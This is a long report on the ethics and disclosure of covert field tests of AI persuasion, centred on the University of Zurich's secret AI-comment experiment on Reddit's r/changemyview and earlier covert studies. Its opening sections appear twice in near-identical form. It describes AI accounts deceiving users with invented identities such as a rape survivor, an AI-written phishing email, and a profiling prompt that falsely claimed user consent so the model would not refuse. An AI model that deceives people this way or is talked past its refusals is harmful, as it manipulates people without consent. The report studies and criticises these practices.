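# Responsible disclosure when AI manipulation is tested on real people

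## What it means to test AI manipulation on real people

Conversational AI systems can change people's minds, and researchers, AI companies and governments run experiments to measure this ability. In most of these experiments, the participants are paid volunteers who have been told they are taking part in research. A field test instead takes place where people ordinarily live, talk or work. A covert test is a field test in which the people affected do not know about the research. The best-known covert test of AI persuasion took place on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, where university researchers posted AI-written comments without telling the forum's members.

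Anyone who runs a covert test faces two questions: what they owe the people who took part without agreeing to, and what to do with the finding. A demonstration that an AI system can manipulate strangers is as useful to anyone who wants to copy the method as it is to the company that could fix the system. Research on human beings has long-standing rules for the first question, and computer security has a settled routine for the second, but neither field designed its rules for the other's problem.

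### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion changes what someone believes or does through reasons or information that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation does so by deception, or by exploiting a weakness in a way that bypasses their judgement. Simon (2026) makes nearly the same distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, includes a clear example of AI persuasion and one of AI manipulation. In the first, a participant in an experiment doubted that burning jet fuel could have brought down the twin towers, because it does not burn hot enough to melt steel. OpenAI's GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to weaken this belief, replied that steel can fail without melting and loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius. This is persuasion, even though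 the researchers chose the conclusion in advance, because the participant can check the figure and decide that it does not settle the matter. The second example is a phishing email, a message meant to trick its reader into clicking a harmful link, which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using an AI-written profile of the target. The email praises the target's recent paper and offers a place on a research project. This is manipulation, because the offer works only as long as the target does not realize it is bait.

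Suppose a surgeon wants a patient to accept an operation and says that 90% of patients survive it, knowing that the equally true "10% die" would put more people off. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Some defend the surgeon because one figure or the other has to come first. The reply is that passengers on a packed train cannot avoid bumping into each other either, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview.

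No general definition has settled such cases. If manipulation is influence that its target does not notice, then nagging and guilt trips fall outside it, because everyone notices those. Defining it as trickery would leave out peer pressure that involves no trickery. The two-part definition above is close to one that the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978. It covers more of the clear cases than either part would alone, but it does not explain what the two parts have in common.

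Conversations that mix fair argument with manipulation are a bigger problem for testers. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and also shames the client about their body. They concede that the distinction between the two kinds of influence is hard to sustain in practice, and they use "persuasion" to cover both, so a "persuasive effect" in this literature may include manipulation. Measurement has the same problem. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, counted how many people changed their minds after talking to a model that was using manipulative tactics. They called the result "persuasive efficacy" because a person who changed their mind might have responded to a fair argument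 in the same conversation.

It is also unsettled whether manipulation has to be intentional. Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023) leaves intent out of its definition of AI persuasion. The engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that Google's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, though Google never meant it to persuade him of that. Leaving intent out seems right for testing, since experiments measure effects on people.

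On the view that manipulation is hidden influence, the tester in a covert test can manipulate the target even if the AI system uses only accurate facts and fair arguments. The target does not know that an experimenter chose the conclusion, and may not know that a machine wrote the words.

### Why anyone runs such tests

Several AI developers now discuss manipulation in the documents they publish with new models. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 recruited people in Britain, the United States and India. Akbulut and colleagues report that each participant first rated a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then chatted with the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group read information cards. Everyone gave a final rating and faced two follow-up choices, one involving money. The researchers told the model to use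 specific manipulative tactics in one condition, and in another gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. The model manipulated when prompted to, and it shifted both beliefs and behaviour. The effects varied by subject and country, enough that a result from one place may not hold in another.

Governments also want evidence of how AI manipulation affects people. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests AI models, took part in what Simon describes as probably the largest public study of its kind. More than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models, and their attitudes moved by about 10 points out of 100 compared with a control group. Regulators enforcing the European Union's AI Act need such evidence because the Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

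Much of the influence would happen on platforms such as social networks and forums, whose operators currently can't measure it well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. That figure leaves out any machine-written text that nobody flagged or recognised, which would presumably include skilful manipulation.

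None of these parties can learn from the laboratory alone how an AI system performs in ordinary life. People in a study read the messages because someone is paying them to. Elsewhere, the persuader has to get their attention first, and Simon argues that this is the hard part. People outside a study also hear competing views and have more to lose by being wrong. These differences suggest that laboratory studies overstate how persuasive AI is. But the studies could also understate it. Volunteers may be on their guard, and their conversations with the model are short, whereas the Safety Report gives evidence that longer and more personal contact makes AI content more persuasive. Ethical experimenters will also hold back the nastier tactics. I don't expect more laboratory studies to settle which error is larger, which is the scientific case for field tests.

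## What it means to test AI manipulation on real people

Conversational AI systems can change people's minds, and researchers, AI companies and governments run experiments to measure this ability. Most of these experiments use paid volunteers who are told that they are taking part in research. A field test instead takes place where people ordinarily live, talk or work. A covert test is a field test in which the people affected do not know that research is taking place. The best-known covert test of AI persuasion took place on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, where university researchers posted AI-written comments without telling members.

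Anyone who runs a covert test faces two questions: what they owe to people who took part without agreeing to, and what to do with the finding. A demonstration that an AI system can manipulate strangers is useful to the company that could fix the system and just as useful to anyone who wants to copy the method. Research on human beings has long-standing rules for the first question and computer security has a settled routine for the second, but neither field designed its rules to handle the other's problem.

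### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion and manipulation both mean changing what someone believes or does. Persuasion does this through reasons or information that the person can inspect and reject, while manipulation does it by deception, or by exploiting a weakness in a way that bypasses their judgement. Simon (2026) makes nearly the same distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*.

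The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, includes two samples of AI output that illustrate the difference between persuasion and manipulation. The first comes from an experiment in which a participant doubted that burning jet fuel could have brought down the twin towers, since it does not burn hot enough to melt steel. OpenAI's GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to weaken this belief, replied that steel can fail without melting and loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius. This is persuasion, even though the researchers chose the conclusion in advance, because the participant can look up the figure and decide that it does not settle the matter. The second sample is a phishing email, a message meant to trick its reader into clicking a harmful link. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote it using an AI-written profile of the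 target. The email praises the target's recent paper and offers a place on a research project. This is manipulation, because the offer is bait and works only if the reader does not realize that.

A surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation might say that 90% of patients survive it, knowing that "10% die" would put more people off. Both statements are true, but philosophers disagree about whether the surgeon is manipulating the patient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Some defend this kind of framing by arguing that one figure or the other has to come first. The reply is that passengers on a packed train cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview.

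No general definition has settled such cases. Defining manipulation as influence that its target does not notice excludes nagging and guilt trips, because everyone notices those. Defining it as trickery excludes peer pressure that involves no tricks. The definition above is close to one that the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978. It covers more of the clear cases than either of its two halves would alone, but it does not explain what the halves have in common.

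Conversations that mix fair argument with manipulation are a problem for testers. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and also shames the client about their body. They concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to sustain in practice, and they use "persuasion" to cover both, so a "persuasive effect" in this literature may include manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* when they measured how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed after a conversation with a model. They called the result "persuasive efficacy" because a person who changed might have responded to either a trick or a fair argument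 in the same conversation.

Whether AI manipulation requires intent is also unsettled. Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023) leaves intent out of its definition of AI persuasion. Google, for example, never meant its LaMDA chatbot to convince the engineer Blake Lemoine that it was sentient, but Lemoine came to believe it was. Leaving intent out seems right for testing, since experimenters measure effects on people.

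On the view that manipulation is hidden influence, the tester in a covert test can manipulate the target even if the AI system produces only accurate facts and fair arguments. The target still does not know that an experimenter chose the conclusion, and may not know that a machine wrote the words.

### Why anyone runs such tests

Several AI developers now discuss manipulation in the documents they publish with new models. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 recruited people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant rated a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Akbulut and colleagues. Some then chatted with the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group read information cards. Everyone then gave a final rating and faced two choices, one involving money. The researchers told the model to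 use specific manipulative tactics in one condition, and in another they gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. The model manipulated when prompted to, and it shifted both beliefs and behaviour. The effects varied enough by subject and country that a result from one place may not hold in another.

Governments also have an interest in these studies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests AI models, took part in what Simon describes as probably the largest public study of its kind. More than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models, and their attitudes moved by about 10 points out of 100 compared with a control group. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so regulators need evidence of the techniques' effects to enforce the ban.

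Much of the influence would happen on platforms such as social networks and forums, but their operators' current counts are a poor guide to its extent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI-generated material makes up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. That figure leaves out machine-written text that nobody flagged or recognised, which would presumably include effective manipulation.

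Laboratory studies alone cannot show how an AI system performs in ordinary life. People in a study read the messages because they are paid to. Elsewhere the persuader has to get their attention first, which Simon thinks is harder than persuading them. People outside the laboratory also hear competing views and have more to lose by being wrong. This suggests that laboratory figures are too high, but they could also be too low. Volunteers may be on their guard, and their conversations with the model are short, whereas the latest research in the Safety Report suggests that longer and more personal contact makes AI content more persuasive. An ethical experimenter will also hold back the nastier tactics. The scientific case for field tests is that more laboratory studies are unlikely to settle which error is larger.

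### Two traditions

Before a study on people begins, an ethics committee reviews the plan. In the United States, this is an institutional review board, or IRB. Participants then give informed consent, meaning they agree after hearing what the research involves and what it risks. Afterwards, the researchers debrief them by explaining what they did and why, and correcting any false beliefs the study left behind. The DeepMind studies followed this pattern. A company committee chaired by independent academics supervised them, and each participant finished with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory comprehension quiz. The researchers also deliberately kept the stakes low because they considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. A covert test goes ahead without informed consent, which the law permits only under set conditions.

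Security disclosure starts from the users of a flawed product. In the standard procedure, called coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and the two sides agree on when to make it public. The period between the private report and publication is the embargo.

Responsible disclosure emerged from a long dispute over how to report software flaws. In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw quietly told the manufacturer. From 1988 a clearinghouse called CERT checked such reports, alerted manufacturers and published the details once a fix existed. According to the security writer Bruce Schneier (2001), manufacturers had no reason to hurry because nothing was published before the fix, and many flaws stayed open for years. Frustrated researchers began to publish everything, sometimes with working demonstration code. Manufacturers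 sped up, but attackers were reading the same mailing lists, and Microsoft's Scott Culp denounced the practice as "information anarchy". A hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy had already written a compromise policy in 2000: contact the manufacturer privately, allow time for a fix, then publish. CRN's *What Constitutes Responsible Disclosure?* credits the policy with informally standardising this approach. People called it "responsible disclosure" until Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated" in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), hoping to get past the argument. Schneier accepted the compromise in a later essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, but argued that it works only while publication remains a real threat.

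The details of responsible disclosure are still changing. For years, Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, gave manufacturers 90 days to fix a flaw. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls the pace of repair that policy encouraged "clearly insufficient" now that attackers can use AI to find and exploit flaws. The basic sequence remains, however, and people have begun to apply it to AI systems themselves. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, define a flaw broadly, to include any behaviour that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A tendency to manipulate users easily fits that definition.

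### Another person's mind as the test system

A security tester can usually prove a flaw by installing the software on their own machine and attacking it. Schneier valued demonstration code because it stops a manufacturer from dismissing the flaw as theoretical, and because anyone can run it again to check that the repair worked. The danger to other people grows as knowledge of the flaw spreads. Harm reduction, one of the principles in CERT/CC's guide *Understanding CVD*, therefore means helping defenders to act without giving attackers an advantage.

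A covert persuasion test uses another person's mind as the test system. Akbulut and colleagues point out that an attempt at manipulation succeeds only if a human being actually changes their view. By the time the tester has a success to disclose, someone has already been manipulated, and no embargo can protect that person. Checking that a fix works means testing it on more people. A mind also cannot be restored to an earlier version. Debriefing may undo a false belief, but only if the tester can find the person and the person listens. The tester cannot rely on complaints as a warning either, because according to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), the most effective manipulation works on people who do not fully realise how or why their judgement is shifting.

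This contrast is easy to exaggerate, because some security flaws exist only in live services that other people use, and part of a finding about AI manipulation needs no human subject. A tester can prompt a model in private and record the manipulative tactics in its output. Akbulut and colleagues call the frequency of such tactics *propensity* and distinguish it from *efficacy*, the change in people. In their data, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. If it did, testers could rely mostly on transcripts and would have little reason to run covert tests.

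That result matters a good deal for disclosure. A developer shown only transcripts can say the problem is theoretical, as software manufacturers once did, and one shown a laboratory study can say that volunteers don't represent the public. Either response pushes the tester closer to experimenting on people who haven't volunteered. In security, a tester could answer the same objection with a piece of code, without harming anyone.

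### The parties

Six parties have a stake in a covert test. The table sets them beside the nearest roles in the guide from CERT/CC.

| Party | Who this is | Nearest role in security disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | The person or organisation that designs and runs the test | Finder and reporter |
| Target | Someone whose beliefs or behaviour the tester tries to change | None |
| Bystander | Someone whom the test reaches without aiming at them, such as a reader of the exchange | None |
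| Community | The group in whose shared space the test happens, with its own rules and often its own moderators | None |
| Platform | The company that runs the service where the test happens | Deployer, loosely |
| Developer | The company that makes the AI model | Vendor |

One organisation can hold two of these roles, as Google DeepMind did when it tested its own model. The platform corresponds only loosely to the deployer in security. A deployer can install the manufacturer's repair, whereas a forum that finds AI-written accounts among its members can ban the accounts but cannot alter the model behind them. The developer can alter the model but may not know who the targets were. In the security process, the targets, bystanders and community count only as members of the public, who learn of a flaw when everyone else does.

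## The covert AI experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview

Members of r/changemyview post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to someone whose comment changes their mind, so the forum keeps a public record of who persuaded whom. From November 2024 to March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich measured AI persuasion by counting the deltas awarded to AI-run accounts, which argued with posters who believed they were talking to other members. The researchers, who have kept their names secret, described their method and early results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, and called the work the first large field experiment on how persuasive language models are.

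### How the experiment worked

Each new post went through six steps:

1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, screened out posts that required knowledge of anything after December 2023, because the training data of at least one of the models stopped there.
2. Software assigned the post at random to one of three conditions: generic, personalised or community-aligned. It balanced the groups by topic and by how hard the posts were to read.
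3. In the personalised condition only, a language model went through the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. Language models drafted 16 candidate replies. In the generic condition they had only the title and text of the post, and in the personalised condition they also had the guessed traits. Both conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The community-aligned condition used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past.
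5. Another language model compared the drafts in pairs and eliminated the loser each time, until one was left.
6. One of the accounts posted the winning draft after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes and never less than 10.

A researcher also read every comment to check that it was not harmful or unethical.

The prompt for the profiling step falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. Presumably the researchers thought a model might otherwise refuse to profile the users. 404 Media quotes the prompt in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

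### The results

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and then discarded every post that someone later deleted, which left 478.

| Condition | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 88th | 75th |
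| Human baseline | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 | | |

The human baseline covers only direct replies to the poster, because the forum's rules require those to challenge the poster's view. Any delta awarded in the discussion beneath a reply counts toward that reply, which, if anything, favors the humans. An average over all members includes many careless comments, so the researchers also ranked the AI against individuals who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The experts were those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

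If the three groups were the same size, about 29 personalised comments and 27 generic ones earned deltas. Profiling strangers from their posting history was the most intrusive part of the design, and it made a difference of about two deltas, which only a far larger test could distinguish from chance. The community-aligned replies earned deltas at about half the rate of the others, but that condition changed both the model and the style, so the reason is unclear.

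The weak point in these figures is the discarded posts, which make up 55% of the total. Deletion may well be related to the outcome. For instance, the forum requires posters to respond to challengers within three hours, so a poster who loses interest is presumably less likely to award a delta and more likely to have the post removed. Dropping such posts would raise the success rate.

If the three groups were equal in size, their rates would average about 14.6%, or roughly 70 deltas from 478 comments. In the worst case, where every discarded post counted as a failure, those 70 deltas would come from 1,061 comments and the rate would fall to about 6.6%. That is still more than twice the unrounded human baseline of 2.7%, and treating deleted posts the same way for human comments could not raise the baseline. The AI accounts probably did beat the average member, but the researchers' claim that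 they did three to six times better is less certain.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, which matches neither percentage. The researchers' rates cover only posts that survived, with one observation per post. The 1,783 comments appear to be everything the accounts wrote, including follow-up replies and comments on posts that later disappeared. The researchers wrote their abstract while the experiment was still running, so the later total may also cover a longer period. About half of the 137 deltas must have come from outside the 478 analysed observations. If some came from the discarded posts, the true rate is above the worst case of 6.6%.

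A delta records that a poster reported a change of mind at the time, and nobody followed up to see whether the change lasted. Some community members asked how the researchers could know that the posters were people and not other bots. People on r/changemyview are also unusual in having asked to be argued with. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a chatbot arguing covertly whenever a topic came up moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations.

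### What the accounts wrote

Another problem with the comparison to human members is that the AI accounts lied about who they were. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* gives several examples. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and gave details of the woman's age and how she chose her victims. Another criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to have worked at a domestic violence shelter. According to The Decoder, others posed as doctors, lawyers, veterans and a surrogate mother.

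Readers can look up a statistic, but they can't check a stranger's memories. Deltas that depended on invented personal stories are evidence of manipulation rather than persuasion. Most of the human members in the baseline were presumably telling the truth about themselves, so the experiment cannot separate the models' ability to argue from their ability to deceive.

Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the 1,532 comments in it. They found that 42.9% adopted an identity, meaning the account claimed in the first person to belong to a demographic group, hold a job or have lived through something. If a separate set of labels is right, 64.7% of the comments appealed to personal experience, which no language model has had.

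The identity label covers any claimed profession as well as the claim to have survived rape, so its percentage does not measure how many of the lies were serious. Jaidka and Ahmed checked a sample of 100 identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors. Their comparison with human writing relies on earlier studies of the forum, in which most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. They acknowledge that a comparison within the same threads still needs to be done. In their summary, they also describe confirmation bias as especially common in the comments, although they found it in 24.4% of them, less often than four other biases.

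They also could not determine which condition or model produced which comment, because the archive does not include that information. For the same reason, the archive cannot be used to confirm The Decoder's suggestion that the false identities were part of the personalised condition. Jaidka and Ahmed also write that at least some of the agents were instructed to disregard ethics in their persuasive exchanges. The wording to that effect that 404 Media published comes from the profiling prompt, which was used in a separate step from writing the replies.

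The sources also disagree about the size of the operation. The archive has about 250 fewer comments than The Decoder reports, and 404 Media gives the total as "more than 1,700". Jaidka and Ahmed count 33 accounts in one place and 34 in another, and their data table lists five subreddits, but their text mentions only r/changemyview. Deleted comments might explain part of this. The differences don't change the overall picture much, but anyone calculating a success rate needs to specify which comments they counted.

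### The ethics review and the disclosure

The plan went to the ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, it was one of four studies in an application on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, and the only one that involved AI bots. A copy of The Atlantic's article in the AI Incident Database places the committee's involvement a year later, but the university's statements to other outlets support the earlier date.

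The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so complying would have meant abandoning the design or getting an exception. The researchers did neither. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's assessments are recommendations without legal force and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. The researchers nevertheless wrote in their abstract that the committee had approved the study.

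Two further claims, if true, weaken that approval. The moderators allege that the researchers switched to personalised replies after the review without returning to the committee. If so, the committee never assessed the profiling. The university told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the experiment only afterwards, and that no Zurich researchers or students were involved while it ran. If so, the experiment relied on the opinion of a university that no longer employed its leader.

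On 17 March 2025, after data collection had ended, the researchers wrote to the moderators and described their message as a disclosure step in the study. After more than a month of argument, the moderators told the forum's members on 26 April what had happened, without naming the researchers. Jaidka and Ahmed describe the experiment as "halted" by the backlash, but by their own dates it had finished before the moderators heard of it.

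This sequence resembles coordinated disclosure, but the moderators were in a very different position from a software manufacturer. They had nothing to fix during the 40 days before the public notice, and the researchers had deceived their community. The moderators also published the notice, so the people the accounts had argued with learned of the experiment from a general announcement by volunteers rather than from the researchers.

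It is unclear whether anyone would have discovered the experiment if the researchers had not disclosed it. They reported that no member had suggested that their comments might be AI-generated. Tom Bartlett, who covered the case for The Atlantic, told NPR (2025) that nobody would have known without the disclosure. But a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before then. Both could be right, since Reddit may have flagged the accounts as fake without knowing who was behind them.

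### The defence and the criticism

The researchers mainly argued that the public needs to know how persuasive these systems are in real life, and that a study could not have shown this if people knew they were reading AI comments. Malicious groups can run the same kind of accounts without telling anyone. The researchers presented their results as a reason for platforms to build better detection before that happens.

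They also argued that the setting limited the harm, because people who post on r/changemyview ask for arguments against their own views and the accounts supplied them. A person checked each comment. The researchers said the profiling used only broad demographic traits, with a two-step process to protect privacy. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and apologised, but considered the research question important enough to justify it.

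In its reply to the moderators' complaint, the university judged that the project had produced important insights, that risks such as trauma were minimal, and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Retraction Watch quotes the reply in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

The critics first rejected the assessment of risk. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. She argued that deceiving people in an online community without their consent is not low-risk, and that the reaction on the forum was evidence of harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University doubted that the forum could serve its purpose if members stopped believing they were arguing with people. That loss of trust also harms members who never interacted with the AI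 accounts, and checking comments one at a time would not reveal it.

Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a cantonal research ethics commission in Switzerland, told Swissinfo that researchers do sometimes deceive participants, but that here they had also deliberately broken the rules on which a community had built its trust. Sprumont also thought the study was scientifically weak, and considered that an ethical failing in itself, because a poor study exposes people to risk while producing little knowledge.

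The researchers' strongest defence is that the experiment had to be realistic. Telling each poster about the AI would have changed what they wanted to measure. The moderators preferred the example of OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data. That harmed nobody, but it involved no real posters who could change their minds or ignore the reply. In a later laboratory study, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. This supports the Reddit experiment's broad conclusion, but not its success rates on a live forum.

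The need for realism explains why the researchers hid the AI from the posters, but not why they hid the project from the moderators, who could have kept the secret. The moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand, and they keep a list of studies the forum has taken part in. They might well have refused this one. The Decoder reports that the researchers apparently expected them to, but that is a poor reason for not asking.

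The need for realism does not justify the invented identities. The researchers could have concealed that an AI was writing and still told the AI not to make up a life story. Posters would have behaved just as naturally, and the results would have shown more about the models' arguments. The invented identities seem to be the hardest part of the experiment to defend, because they were the most offensive deception and also made the measurement worse.

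The human check offered less protection than it appears to. The researchers maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, but according to The Decoder, one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The reviewers also let through the invented story of statutory rape, which suggests that they looked for dangerous content but did not consider a false biography harmful. The Decoder also found that the claim about broad traits did not fully match the plan the researchers had preregistered, which included instructions to use personal information to make the arguments more persuasive.

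### The aftermath

Before the moderators went public, the university had dealt with their complaint by giving the principal investigator a formal warning, but it told them that it had no power to block publication. On 28 April, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said that the company was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned the accounts. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that Reddit also said it would do more to verify that its users are human.

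Within days the researchers decided not to publish, which the university said was their own choice. They offered the community a "full and deeply felt apology" and promised never to use the dataset again. Their abstract had already been circulating for some time, and although they closed public access to it by 30 April, Retraction Watch linked to a copy it had downloaded. The main findings therefore stayed public, but the full analysis, which might have settled the questions about deleted posts and false identities, did not appear. People disagree about whether anyone else should use the released comments.

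The university opened an internal investigation, and its ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before the studies begin. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, told Swissinfo that, based on press reports, the profiling may have violated data protection law. She had not opened a formal investigation because she first had to establish whether the university or the individual researchers were responsible.

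No outcome from the internal investigation, the commissioner's office or Reddit's legal demands appears to be public. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) mention the warning, the banned accounts and the withdrawn abstract, but no later finding or penalty.

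## Earlier covert experiments and how they were received

Researchers were running covert tests online about twenty years before the r/changemyview experiment. They have hidden posts by people's friends, impersonated students and sent software developers deliberately faulty code. The reactions have ranged from a few dozen complaints to a ban on a university. Four of the six studies below took place between 2005 and 2021, and the other two appeared as papers in 2026. All six involved people who had not agreed to take part, though none measured how persuasive a language model is.

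### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page that shows users a selection of their friends' posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock's *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) describes a test of whether emotions can spread without direct interaction. Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a list. It hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For two control groups, the software hid a similar share of posts at random.

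People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. None of these differences exceeded 0.02 standard deviations. Such a small average effect does not rule out harm to a few people who were already in distress, and the researchers describe no screening for them. The only selection rule they describe is that users viewed Facebook in English.

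The researchers treated each user's acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent, although users cannot learn from a general policy what a particular experiment involves. Two of the three authors had worked on the study at Cornell University, whose institutional review board decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The public learned of it from the journal article in June 2014, more than two years after the experiment.

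The journal published a formal note of concern that July. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. But as a private company, Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, the US federal policy on human research, and the journal did not retract the paper.

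### Social phishing at Indiana University

In April 2005, researchers at Indiana University tested whether they could trick students there into giving up their passwords. They collected lists of friends from social networking sites and sent students aged 18 to 24 an email that appeared to come from a friend. The email linked to a site outside the university that asked for their university login. The site checked each password against the university's system without storing it.

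In *Social Phishing*, a preprint, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) report that 349 of the 487 students (72%) who received an email that appeared to come from a friend entered a valid password. In a control group, the email came from an invented stranger with a university address, and 15 of 94 students (16%) entered one. A coding error spoiled a third version, sent to 260 students. The three groups add up to 841 people, but the researchers say they phished 921 and do not account for the other 80. They also used the names of 810 people as false senders.

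This study had the most thorough review of the four older cases. The university's full IRB committee reviewed the phishing plan and waived consent because a warning would have changed the result. The researchers coordinated with the university's IT policy and security offices. Afterwards they emailed a debriefing to the people they had phished and the people they had impersonated, with a link to a blog for anonymous comments.

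The published version, *Social Phishing* (2007), reports 30 complaints, from 1.7% of the participants, and seven requests to be excluded from the data. Most of the 440 blog posts were supportive, but some students wanted the researchers fired, prosecuted or expelled. Some of the impersonated students thought their computers had a virus, and all of this happened near the end of the semester. Nobody on the blog admitted to having fallen for the email, which the researchers attributed to denial. Embarrassment may also have kept some people from complaining, so the 30 complaints probably understate the distress.

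Outsiders used the blog to attack students who had complained, and the researchers closed it after three days. The university still based a campus-wide warning campaign on the study's results, and according to Indiana University's page on *Social Phishing*, the article was among its journal's most downloaded of 2007.

### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

Anyone can propose code changes, called patches, to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and developers called maintainers review them. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota set out to show that a malicious contributor could get a security hole past this review. They found three minor bugs and wrote a patch of fewer than five lines for each. Each patch seemed to fix its bug but also introduced the last condition needed for a security hole.

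Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, say they pointed out the flaw and supplied a correct patch as soon as a maintainer replied "looks good". Counts of the emails differ slightly. A timeline by Linux's Technical Advisory Board, which the developer Pavel Machek (2021) quotes, lists five emails sent under false identities. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four patches, one of them valid, but its count starts five days later.

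Wu and Lu did not go to their IRB until critics told them to. The IRB then ruled that the study was not human research, and Wu and Lu defended the ruling by saying that they were studying a process and collecting no personal data. That defense is hard to accept, because the process consists of people reading code and deciding whether to trust it.

The study became public in November 2020, when Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter. Four security specialists complained to the conference that had accepted the paper. In *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two colleagues wrote that the kernel developers they had contacted seemed never to have heard of the work. Wu and Lu maintain that they reported their findings to the Linux community before submitting the paper.

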